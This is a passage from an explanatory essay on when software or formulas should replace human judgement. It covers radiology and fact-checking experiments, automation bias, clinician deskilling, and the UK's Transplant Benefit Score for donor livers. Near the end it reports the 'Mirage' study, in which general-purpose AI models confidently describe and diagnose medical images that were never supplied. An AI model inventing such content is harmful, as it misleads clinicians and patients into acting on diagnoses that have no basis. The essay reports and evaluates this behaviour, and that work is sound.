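| Software alone | 73.3% |
| Software when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
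| Software when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

When people had the last word on every statement, the results were no better than with software alone, even though the people had useful knowledge. Dividing the statements between people and software made better use of that knowledge. Once the software had handled the statements where its confidence was high, showing people its probability for the rest made almost no difference.

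The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In the radiology experiment, the researchers instead traced the problem to the weight radiologists gave the software. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly better than the software alone. As in Ahsen and colleagues' model, the case for dividing the work weakens as software improves, so an employer or hospital would have to keep checking whether dividing it still helps.

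### What more than 100 experiments found

These results fit a broader pattern. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 or so standard deviations. Combinations tended to fall short of the better of the two when the task was a decision or when the AI was better than the people. They did relatively better when the task was to create something, such as a text, and tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.

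That last finding matters most for the outcome gain. People argue for handing decisions to software when it is more accurate than they are, and in those cases adding a human judgement tends to reduce accuracy. This is probably because someone who is good at a task is also better at noticing when advice about it is wrong.

Still, a particular hospital cannot decide what to do from an average over 106 experiments alone. Many of the experiments tested untrained people on unfamiliar tasks. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, only three divided the work between people and AI by their strengths. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes starting from the task when deciding how people and AI should work together, because the type of task and their relative ability affect whether combining them improves or worsens performance.

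Some medical results are more encouraging. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports on 11 radiologists and a model that each made assessments with and without the other's support. Without support, high-confidence answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than low-confidence ones. With support, the difference was 33 points. Radiologists who can better tell when they are likely to be wrong should also be better at deciding when to overrule the software.

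The breast screening results also look encouraging, but neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested whether screening would have improved further if radiologists had accepted more of the software's answers.

### Whose warning radiologists act on

Murphy's *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a Swedish study in which radiologists and a commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. If a radiologist or the program flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided together whether to recall the woman. They discussed 5,489 scans and recalled 1,348 women.

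| Who flagged the scan | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Software only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist and the software | 38.6% | 25% |

The radiologists recalled 57.2% of the women whose scans two radiologists had flagged, but fewer than 5% of those whose scans only the software had flagged. Given that second figure, the cancer rates must be shares of the women recalled, although Murphy describes them as shares of all flagged scans.

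On these figures, 1,000 scans flagged by one radiologist alone would lead to 142 recalls and the detection of about 5 cancers. The same number flagged by the software alone would lead to 46 recalls and the detection of about 10 cancers. The radiologists acted on a colleague's warning about three times as often as on the software's, although the software's warnings led them to find about twice as many cancers.

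As in MASAI, the radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the software's warnings, and only later diagnoses could show how many cancers they missed. The low cancer rate among women recalled after a colleague's warning is more informative. Radiologists recalled about 29 women for each cancer found when a colleague had raised the concern, but only between four and five when the software had. If they had applied the same standard to both, they would probably have dismissed more of their colleagues' warnings, accepted more of the software's, or both.

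### Automation bias

People can also trust software too much. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead them to accept a machine's wrong answer even when they would have been right without it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

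This result can be consistent with the finding that radiologists give software too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues measured an average across many readings, and their estimates varied considerably between radiologists. The advice differed in form, since Dratsch's readers saw a finished classification, which is easy to adopt, while the radiologists in the larger experiment saw probabilities and had to decide how to use them. The same radiologist could also reject good advice about a scan she feels sure of and accept bad advice about one she finds difficult.

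Radiologists therefore need to rely on the software in the right cases, and a hospital cannot achieve this just by telling them to trust it more or less. Relying on it in the right cases is harder when they put less work into their own reading. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement that the software rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% probability of being true. That saves time when the software is right, but makes a mistake harder to catch when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

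### Losing the skill to disagree

Relying on software may also make people worse at the task over time. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths, but they still did some examinations without it.

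The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

Loss of skill is only one possible explanation, because nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period. The centres did many more examinations in the later period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. Unless the software was useless, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to learn. The doctors may instead have got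 used to waiting for the software to highlight something, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

A radiologist can catch the software's mistakes only if she can read the image without it, and she may get less practice the more she uses it. That possibility weakens the case for giving a human the last word. Radiologists would keep practising if hospitals assigned them some X-rays to read without the software, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. But they would mostly see the difficult ones, and might lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like.

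### Four ways to handle a disagreement

Suppose a man with a cough has a chest X-ray. The software flags a shadow on his right lung, but the radiologist thinks the lung is normal. The hospital's records show that the software is right in two out of three disagreements, as in the invented table.

One option is to defer to the more accurate party. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, trace a version of this view to Grote and Berens (2020), who discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about skin cancer with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought deferring to the algorithm could seem reasonable because it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. If the radiologist knows nothing special about the man, deferring is the best choice, and he should have further tests. But suppose she knows that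 he had surgery on that lung and that an old X-ray shows the same shadow. The two-in-three record covers disagreements in general, so it no longer applies to him. She has the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, and deferring would send him for a needless scan.

Another option is to let the radiologist decide. Pozzi and colleagues find this approach in many laws and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output. This works well in the case of the surgical scar, but they point out that such rules rarely specify when a person should use this power. When there is no scar, the radiologist may dismiss the warning just because she sees nothing, and she will be wrong two times out of three. A hospital could ask her to record which fact the software lacked, such as the old X-ray, and not accept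 "looks normal to me" as an answer.

Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a second human opinion whenever a physician and the software disagree about a diagnosis. Two physicians can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility, which software cannot do. For this man, a colleague could confirm that the shadow is a scar. If there is no scar, she may miss the same faint shadow, because she has much the same training and is looking at the same image. Suppose that across the 150 disagreements she sides with the software in 60 of the 100 cases where it is right, and with the first radiologist in 40 of the 50 where it is wrong. That gives 900 correct readings, the same number as deferring to the software, but requires 150 more readings. In the Swedish discussions, which were also a kind of second opinion, more than 95% of the warnings that came from the software alone were dismissed.

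The rule also doesn't catch the 50 X-rays that both the radiologist and the software get wrong, because nobody looks again when the two agree. Pozzi and colleagues warn that such agreement can make a physician more confident in her mistake.

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for giving radiologists and software separate roles. One arrangement they propose assigns some cases to each, which would avoid many disagreements. Suppose the software is confident about 600 of the 1,000 X-rays and right about 588 of them. On the other 400, it is right 312 times and the radiologist 340 times. If the software reads only the 600 and the radiologist only the 400, 928 readings are correct.

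| Rule | Correct readings | Readings by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 850 | 1,000 |
| Radiologist decides, with exceptions no better than chance | 875 | 1,000 |
| Always defer to the software | 900 | 1,000 |
| Second opinion on every disagreement | 900 | 1,150 |
| Divide the X-rays in advance | 928 | 400 |

Dividing the X-rays between the software and radiologists works best here because the software's mistakes are concentrated among X-rays with low confidence scores. A hospital can check its own records for this pattern. But dividing the X-rays may not help this man. If the software gives the shadow a high confidence score, he goes for more tests before anyone who knows about his surgery reads the X-ray. The hospital could reduce such mistakes by having a radiologist read the X-rays of everyone who has had chest surgery, whatever the software's score.

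These rules all work less well when the disagreement is about treatment. In Pozzi and colleagues' main example, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has bled from the gut before. An imaginary program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to watch and wait, partly because the patient is worried about bleeding. Deferring to the program would ignore that worry, and a second opinion could take too long. The physician might instead settle on a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the program had first suggested. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure can cover every disagreement.

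That argument is convincing for treatment but less so for screening, where radiologists read thousands of similar images and the programme needs some rule. The patient with the clot also has a say in the decision, unlike a person waiting for an X-ray result. Even if the physician and the software agreed on the chances of another clot and of a serious bleed, someone would still have to decide which risk is worse, and that should be the patient, who will live with the result.

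## Allocating donor livers by formula

When several patients need the same donor liver, their wishes cannot settle who gets it. Until 2018, British clinicians usually chose the recipient. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that each donor hospital belonged to the zone of one transplant centre. If no patient with special priority needed the liver, it went to that centre, whose doctors picked one of their own patients. Since 20 March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked patients from all seven British centres on one national list.

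The formula covers most adults on the ordinary waiting list, but only when the donor died of a brain injury. If the donor died after the heart stopped, doctors at the nearest centre still choose who gets the liver, according to the charity British Liver Trust. According to figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, these donors provided about a quarter of the transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Their livers are roughly twice as likely to fail, so comparing the two groups of patients would not show whether the formula allocates livers better than doctors do.

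### Need, utility or benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working group in 2013 to find a better system. The group wanted to minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joins it. It could rank patients by need (who will die soonest without a transplant), by utility (who will live longest with one) or by benefit (whose life the transplant will extend most). The three rankings can put different people first, as these invented patients show.

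| Patient | Months alive in the next five years without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain | First in line by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 24 | 22 | Need |
| B | 40 | 58 | 18 | Utility |
| C | 10 | 54 | 44 | Benefit |

Most countries rank patients by need, partly because survival after a transplant is hard to predict, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The British group recommended ranking by benefit in 2014. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation that compared all three aims with the old system. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life across the population.

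### How the score works

For each liver and each eligible patient, the formula calculates

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant,

counting only the next five years, or 1,826 days. A patient who can expect 1,600 days with the liver and 400 without it scores 1,200. The predictions use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, type of disease and blood test results, and six about the donor, such as age and cause of death. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists them all.

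The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and her doctors have 45 minutes to answer. They can decline a liver that seems wrong for her, but they can't give it to another of their patients. This lets them act on information the formula leaves out without choosing who benefits. If the doctors of seven patients decline because of a problem with the donor or the liver, every centre gets the offer at once and can accept it for any suitable patient. A liver typically needed two offers to named patients, and one patient received 34 offers.

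Some patients need a transplant for reasons that the score captures badly, such as unbearable itching. They have their own list, ordered by waiting time. When a liver reaches the ordinary waiting list, a random draw gives this smaller group a 10% chance of getting it.

### Two patients and a five-year limit

Suppose a 65-year-old man would live one year without a transplant and ten with one. A 30-year-old woman would live two years without one and 30 with one. The available liver is the right size and blood group for both. The table shows how many years of life gained the formula would count for each patient over different periods.

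| Years counted | Gain for the man of 65 | Gain for the woman of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 15 | 9 | 13 |
| No limit | 9 | 28 |

With a five-year limit, the man gets the liver, although the woman would gain 19 more years from it. Both would survive the full five years after the operation, so they score equally on survival with a transplant. The only remaining difference is how long each could live without one, and the woman ranks lower because she could live longer. A score meant to measure benefit therefore ranks patients who do well after surgery mostly by need.

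PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, says the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data. The groups want the formula to give more weight to years gained after the fifth. But extending the limit to ten years would not help the woman in this example. She would come first only if the formula counted more than 11 years, and predictions that far ahead would be much less certain.

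### Deaths before and after the change

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplant did not get worse. This matches the simulation's projection, although the paper's authors include the group that helped develop the scheme.

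Later figures are less clear. Before the change, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

The comparison between the two systems was not randomised, and the supply of livers and the pandemic also affected these figures. From March to July 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant let centres give a liver offered to a named patient to any other urgent case. The share of patients who got a transplant within a year has varied between 59% and 74%, and fewer people die waiting when more of them get livers, whether doctors or a formula choose the recipients. So the formula probably saved lives at first, but the later figures don't show that the improvement lasted.

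### Did the formula predict well?

In 2023 the website agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible. Someone who can safely wait longer should sometimes do so, and whether this gap is fair depends on whether younger patients can.

Attia, Webb and colleagues examined this in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), a modelling study that the patient groups quote. They calculated scores using the records of 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit and some artificial data. Older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual blood-test measure of severity, but their predicted survival was very different.

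| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored nearly twice as high as the younger ones, almost entirely because the formula predicted that they would die much sooner without a transplant. Some older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer. The American system and the one shared by several European countries favoured neither age group.

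An older person may well die sooner than a younger one with the same blood results, but the records could also exaggerate the difference. Suppose 40 of 100 young patients would die within a year without a transplant, and doctors give livers to 30 of those 40 in time. Only 10 of the remaining 70 die, or 14%. A model that ignores why the 30 left the list will underestimate the risk of waiting for young patients, because doctors had already treated most of those who would have died. Statisticians can correct for this only if the records show why doctors chose those patients. Attia and colleagues warn of biases in the waiting-list data, but their study can't show how much of the difference is real.

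It also contains evidence in the formula's favour. After 2018, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates became equal across age groups. This suggests that older patients had previously been dying at a higher rate. If so, the formula may have corrected one injustice as well as creating another.

A transplant can extend the life of a patient with liver cancer, but many of these patients still have a fairly healthy liver and can live for some time without a transplant. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, an analysis of American data, found that patients without cancer were likely to gain more. A formula that scores benefit could therefore correctly rank cancer patients lower. But Attia and colleagues argued in a letter to the Lancet in March 2023 that the British formula's output was implausible.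 According to the patient groups, NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the formula to deal with an unintended consequence for cancer patients. Two years after the letter, the groups were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

Even routine maintenance changed the scores. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* reports that statisticians got "unexpected results" when they tried to update the formula with newer data. They traced these to the model's baseline year of registration, and the advisory group agreed to use a later year. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 the service also removed the effect of being in hospital from the scores of patients without cancer, although the effect was statistically significant. People therefore still influence who gets a liver, through decisions that each apply to thousands of patients.

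### Did it aim at the right outcome?

Better predictions would not settle whether a 65-year-old man or a 30-year-old woman should get a liver. If the formula counted every year of life, it would nearly always favour the young, and the man could object that he will die within a year without this liver, while the woman can wait for another donor. His objection is good even if the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, because the score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever and so ignores her chance of getting one later.

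Suppose the woman has a 90% chance of getting another liver in time, the man has a 50% chance, and a later transplant would bring each of them the same gain as one now. If he gets this liver, she loses 10% of her 28-year gain on average, or 2.8 years. If she gets it, he loses half of his nine-year gain, or 4.5 years. The liver should then go to him. But if older patients keep overtaking her and her chance falls to 80%, her expected loss rises to 5.6 years, and the liver should go to her. The right ranking depends on how often patients like her get another offer in time, which the formula does not take into account.

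The score also counts a day of severe illness as equal to a day of good health. One patient told the groups that by the second year of a three-year wait, they could do little except nap on the sofa. Another, who got a liver at 27, had secretly planned suicide if life on the list got any worse. Both survived, so the score does not count their years of waiting as a loss.

The fall in deaths in the first two years was a real benefit, and preventing deaths may deserve more weight than relieving illness. But death figures don't measure illness, so they can't show whether the scheme achieved this by leaving some patients too ill to work or sleep for years. A system that reduced both deaths and illness would be better than one that reduced deaths alone, and the results so far don't show which kind Britain has.

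### What surgeons gave up

Surgeons lost a choice with serious consequences, but probably few of them valued it for its own sake. A surgeon who has treated two patients for years may be relieved that he no longer has to choose which of them gets the liver. Scanlon felt the same about choosing between a friend and a stranger for a job. The change also singled nobody out, since it applied to every surgeon.

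The formula made allocation more consistent for patients by giving the same facts the same weight in every hospital. Under the old system, someone in Edinburgh could die while a healthier person in Birmingham got a liver because the donor lived nearby. Within a centre, a patient whose surgeon argued well could move ahead of one whose surgeon was less assertive or away. Centres still have to send in recent test results, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* explains, so a patient whose hospital is slow to send them may have the wrong rank.

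A formula is also easier to check for unfairness than surgeons' judgement. Attia and colleagues could run the formula on 1,808 patients and see how age affected the scores. Nobody could have tested surgeons' judgement this way, so a similar preference among surgeons for older or younger patients might have gone unnoticed for decades.

### Contesting a ranking

That kind of check helps researchers more than patients. The groups say it isn't clear how much weight each fact carries. A patient's rank also changes with every donor, so she has no fixed place in the queue to ask about. The allocation policy refers to mechanisms for exceptional cases, but *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement from the charity PSC Support, reports that patients are frustrated because they can neither understand nor query their priority. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease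 that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

Doctors can bypass the formula for some of these patients by giving them livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which each centre still allocates itself. PSC Support calls this a lifeline and wants to keep it until a new system has proved fair. But it helps a patient only if their own surgeon also thinks the formula treats them badly, and these livers are riskier.

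An appeals process would be fairer, as long as it did not again favor patients with persuasive surgeons. Moving one patient up moves others down, and those patients are not there to argue. Like a radiologist who overrules software, the surgeon should have to name a fact that the formula lacks, such as that the patient gets infections twice a week, and a panel from other hospitals could judge it. If surgeons kept citing the same fact, the formula could give extra points to every patient it applied to, including those whose surgeons had never appealed.

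A formal review of the scheme has recommended changes along these lines. According to PSC Support, the review's draft called for a simpler score based on need, standard extra points for certain diagnoses, an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. It also recommended no longer using age as an unadjusted factor and including quality of life, though it acknowledged that there are few reliable ways to measure quality of life. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the study on age. PSC Support has reason to press for speed, since it says some earlier changes had waited more than five years. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's public web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still listed the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

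Leaving out age may also lead to more deaths. If older patients die sooner at the same level of illness, a score that ignores age will sometimes give a liver to a younger patient who could have waited. The service could estimate how often this would happen by running the old and new scores on the same waiting list before it switches. It would then have to decide how many additional deaths among older patients, if any, it would accept to give younger ones a better chance.

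## When a human should still make the call

A formula decides who gets the first offer of most British donor livers, while in most firms a person still makes the final choice of whom to hire. Both arrangements can be defensible. The cases so far suggest eight tests for deciding whether software or a formula should take over a decision:

1. People agree on what a good outcome is, and someone can check whether it happened.
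2. This version of the software, used on these people, does better than the best human arrangement available to them.
3. The gain is large for the people who bear the result.
4. Making the choice has little representative or symbolic value, either for the decider or for the affected person.
5. The affected person keeps some choice, such as refusing the software or getting a second opinion.
6. Accountable people set the aim and the threshold.
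7. Somebody can find mistakes in time to put them right.
8. Somebody answers for mistakes by explaining them, correcting them and paying for harm where that is due.

In the table, "yes" means that a case passes the test, which favours the software. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Decision | 1. Agreed aim | 2. Beats people | 3. Large gain | 4. Little lost | 5. Own choice | 6. Accountable aim | 7. Mistakes found | 8. Someone answers |
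|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a close colleague | Partly | Unknown | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Shortlisting résumés | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Selecting trainee pilots | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Replacing the second reader of most mammograms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Clearing low-risk mammograms | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
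| Reading TB X-rays where there is no radiologist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Reading eye photographs in primary care | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Reporting normal chest X-rays | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Allocating donor livers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Using software to replace the second reader of most mammograms comes closest to passing every test. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using the software found more cancers with fewer readings, women could decline its use, and a radiologist still read every scan.

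TB software and eye photographs do better than people mainly because many patients would otherwise get no reading at all. The TB software might fail these tests in a hospital with a good radiologist on duty, so each hospital or programme has to ask what its own patients would get without it.

The case for software also differs between two steps in hiring. Software beat the résumé screeners in Cowgill's experiment, but nobody has shown that it beats a manager who has interviewed the finalists, and the manager has much more to lose than a screener. Asking whether software should take over "hiring" or "radiology" as a whole therefore makes little sense.

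### What to do when a case fails a test

People should still make the decision when they can't agree on its aim or can't check the result, because then nobody can show that the software is better. They should also make it when the software doesn't improve on the human arrangement in outcomes or cost, because then there is no benefit to weigh against the value of choice.

People don't all have to agree on the aim. They disagree, for example, about whether a donor liver should go to the sickest patient or to the one who would gain the most years of life. Surgeons who choose between their own patients also have to take a side, and they do it in private. It is better for a public body to choose the aim openly, after hearing from patients, and apply it to everyone. Disagreement about values is a reason for people to set the aim, but it doesn't follow that a person should decide every case.

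Accountable people must also set the threshold, and somebody must answer for mistakes. A hospital that doesn't meet these requirements can appoint someone to choose the threshold, investigate missed cases and switch the software off if it gets worse, instead of going back to human readers. How much compensation patients get is a matter of degree, and TB screening without a compensation scheme is still much better than no screening.

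Deciding whether a human should still make the call means weighing how much outcomes would improve otherwise against how much it matters that the person gets to choose. A person's wish to choose counts for more when they will live with the result, so a patient's wish counts most, a hiring manager's less, and a radiologist's least.

Giving someone a different choice doesn't make up for the one they lose. Bhargava and Assadi point out that a manager who decides to defer to an algorithm has made a choice, but still loses the value of choosing his colleagues. Similarly, helping to set the software's threshold doesn't make up for the scans a radiologist no longer reads. She should help set it because her knowledge benefits patients.

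Decisions also differ in how much choice they leave the affected person and how likely mistakes are to be found. If a patient can easily see a specialist after software gives an all-clear, a modest gain may be enough to justify using the software. The evidence should be stronger when a mistake is permanent, as when a liver goes to the wrong patient. Patients on the waiting list also can't opt out of being ranked against each other, and the closest substitute for opting out is an appeal.

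### Why accuracy should not come first

A simpler rule would be to use whichever method is more accurate and apply the other tests only to break ties. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh defends something like this even for judges, because he cares about the result rather than the process that led to it. Tasioulas (2024) explains in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that Volokh would let software replace a judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges.

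The rule protects patients from professionals who overrate their own judgement, and it would give the same answer as the eight tests in many medical cases. But accuracy has more than one measure. In the first section's example, a lower threshold found one more cancer and called back 50 more healthy people. Someone has to compare those two results before saying which threshold is better.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that there can be a correct answer to whether a defendant committed a crime, but not necessarily to how long the sentence should be. Software can try to predict whether the defendant will reoffend, but it can't determine how much that risk should affect the sentence. People therefore have to choose the aim of sentencing before they compare accuracy.

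Accuracy can also depend on conditions that nobody noticed. Tasioulas describes software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, partly by detecting snow. Such software could be right about nearly every photograph until someone tested it on huskies in snow. Any comparison with people therefore has to cover the version of the software and the population in question, and somebody has to keep looking for mistakes afterwards.

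A defender of the accuracy rule could accept all this and say he always meant long-run accuracy for an aim that people have chosen. He would then agree with most of the eight tests, but still disagree about whether a patient's own wish should count. Suppose a woman wants a radiologist to read her mammogram, although software would find one more cancer in every 100,000 scans, and she would bear the extra risk herself. The accuracy rule gives her wish no weight, whereas the eight tests let her refuse the software if the programme can spare a radiologist.

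The eight tests also have a drawback, because a health service that waits for proof may withhold something useful. The amount of evidence it needs should depend on the alternative. WHO recommended TB software on low-certainty evidence, which is reasonable where no one would otherwise read the X-ray, but the same evidence would be a poor reason to dismiss a hospital's radiologists.

### The price of keeping a human reader

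Cancers found and a woman's wish for a human reading have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. But a screening programme can work out what it gives up to keep the human:

price = outcomes of the best arrangement without the human − outcomes of the best arrangement with the human.

In AITIC, a Spanish trial, software cleared low-risk mammograms and helped radiologists read the riskier ones. This strategy found about 10 more cancers per 10,000 women than ordinary double reading. The extra detections came from the software's help with the riskier scans, so radiologists could read the low-risk scans themselves without losing that benefit.

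A fair comparison should therefore focus on the 6,363 low-risk scans in every 10,000. If two radiologists read each of these scans, they make 12,726 readings, which take about 255 hours at 50 scans an hour. In AITIC, radiologists found about 3.5 cancers per 10,000 women this way. Keeping the radiologists finds more cancers among these women, but what is given up depends on what else they could do with the 255 hours.

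Radiologists could use some of that time to screen women who would otherwise get no screening. They make about 0.73 readings per woman when software clears the low-risk scans, so the 12,726 readings would be enough for about 17,500 more women. At AITIC's detection rate, radiologists would find about 127 cancers among them.

| Share of the time used to screen more women | Cancers found among those women | Cancers no longer found in low-risk scans | Price of keeping the readers, in cancers |
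|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| 3% | 3.8 | 3.5 | About 0 |
| 10% | 12.7 | 3.5 | About 9 |
| All | 127 | 3.5 | About 124 |

If the programme would use more than about 3% of the radiologist time saved to screen additional women, it finds more cancers overall by leaving the low-risk scans to software. If it has plenty of radiologists and already screens every woman, it finds more cancers by having radiologists read those scans, though the readings cost money and cause false alarms. At MASAI's recall rate for low-scoring scans, finding 3.5 cancers would mean recalling about 150 women.

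These figures are based on the assumptions that only a shortage of radiologists keeps the programme from screening more women, and that those women have the same cancer rate. They also count every cancer equally, although some would never cause harm. A programme would have to use its own numbers. It could also look for a way to keep a human reader that uses less radiologist time. With one radiologist per low-risk scan instead of two, the number of cancers missed by keeping human readers would fall from about 9 to about 3 in the 10% row, as long as the one radiologist found the same cancers as the pair.

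The programme could then ask women whether they would want radiologists to read the low-risk scans if, for every 10,000 women screened, this found three or four more cancers among the women with those scans but left about 13 undetected among other women. Some might say yes. We can't tell from the surveys in the earlier section, because they asked whether women wanted a human reader without mentioning any trade-off.

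Bhargava and Assadi want firms that give up interviews to do so knowing which values they are risking. It seems fair to ask those who keep a human decider to know what they are risking too. In the earlier example, a manager who picks freely from a shortlist of five gives up at most four points of predicted performance, and the owners of his firm can decide whether that is too much.

### General-purpose models that describe missing X-rays

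Each AI product has to be compared with people separately. The software in AITIC and MASAI scores mammograms, and researchers tested it on tens of thousands of women. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also discuss an X-ray, but evidence about mammography software doesn't show how well they do it.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study that had not yet been peer reviewed, tested what such models do when the image is missing. The researchers asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images in 20 categories, including medicine, without supplying the images. On average, the models described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of a kind common in tests of these models, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

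Asadi and colleagues call such an invented image a mirage. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical images, 200 times each. The diagnoses were heavily skewed towards disease, with heart attacks and melanoma among the most common. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model might diagnose skin cancer.

The researchers also gave four models the questions from six standard tests of image understanding, with and without the images. They calculated a "mirage score":

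mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with the images.

The average mirage score was 70% to 80%, and the medical tests were among the easiest to answer without the images. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right with the images and 45 without them has a mirage score of 75%. If each question has four possible answers, random guessing gets about 25 right, so the other 20 correct answers must come from general knowledge or clues in the wording.

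Researchers trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading general-purpose models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. A company that advertises a higher score than radiologists on a test like this has therefore not shown that its model can replace them.

The study shows that a high score and a convincing explanation are not enough to tell whether a model used the image. It doesn't show that the models ignore an image when they have one, and they answered more questions correctly with the images.

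Companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. But Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model could produce more mirages than an older one. *Mirage Probes* (June 2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, and tests whether the model's internal activity reveals which answers would have been much the same without the image.

A hospital can make the simpler comparison itself by removing the images from a set of past cases and checking whether the model's answers change. If they hardly change, the hospital should not use the model to read scans. If they do change, the model would still have to outperform the hospital's own readers on the hospital's own patients.

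Specialised software can also learn misleading clues, but staff can more easily see when it has failed to read an image. In MASAI, for example, two radiologists read the few scans that the software could not score. When a score is missing, staff know they need a human reader, but a detailed description of an X-ray that doesn't exist gives them no such warning.

Futurism cited the Stanford study as a reason to doubt Mitchell Katz's plan to let software read mammograms first in New York's public hospitals. The study is a weak objection to mammography software, though it would be a strong one if Katz wanted to use a general-purpose model. AITIC is much better evidence about mammography software.

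### What the law requires

In the United States, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's rules require a physician with specific qualifications to interpret each mammogram. Changing New York's rules would therefore not be enough for Katz's plan. These physicians must normally have interpreted at least 960 mammograms in the past two years. A radiologist at a small clinic might struggle to reach that number if software cleared two thirds of the scans.

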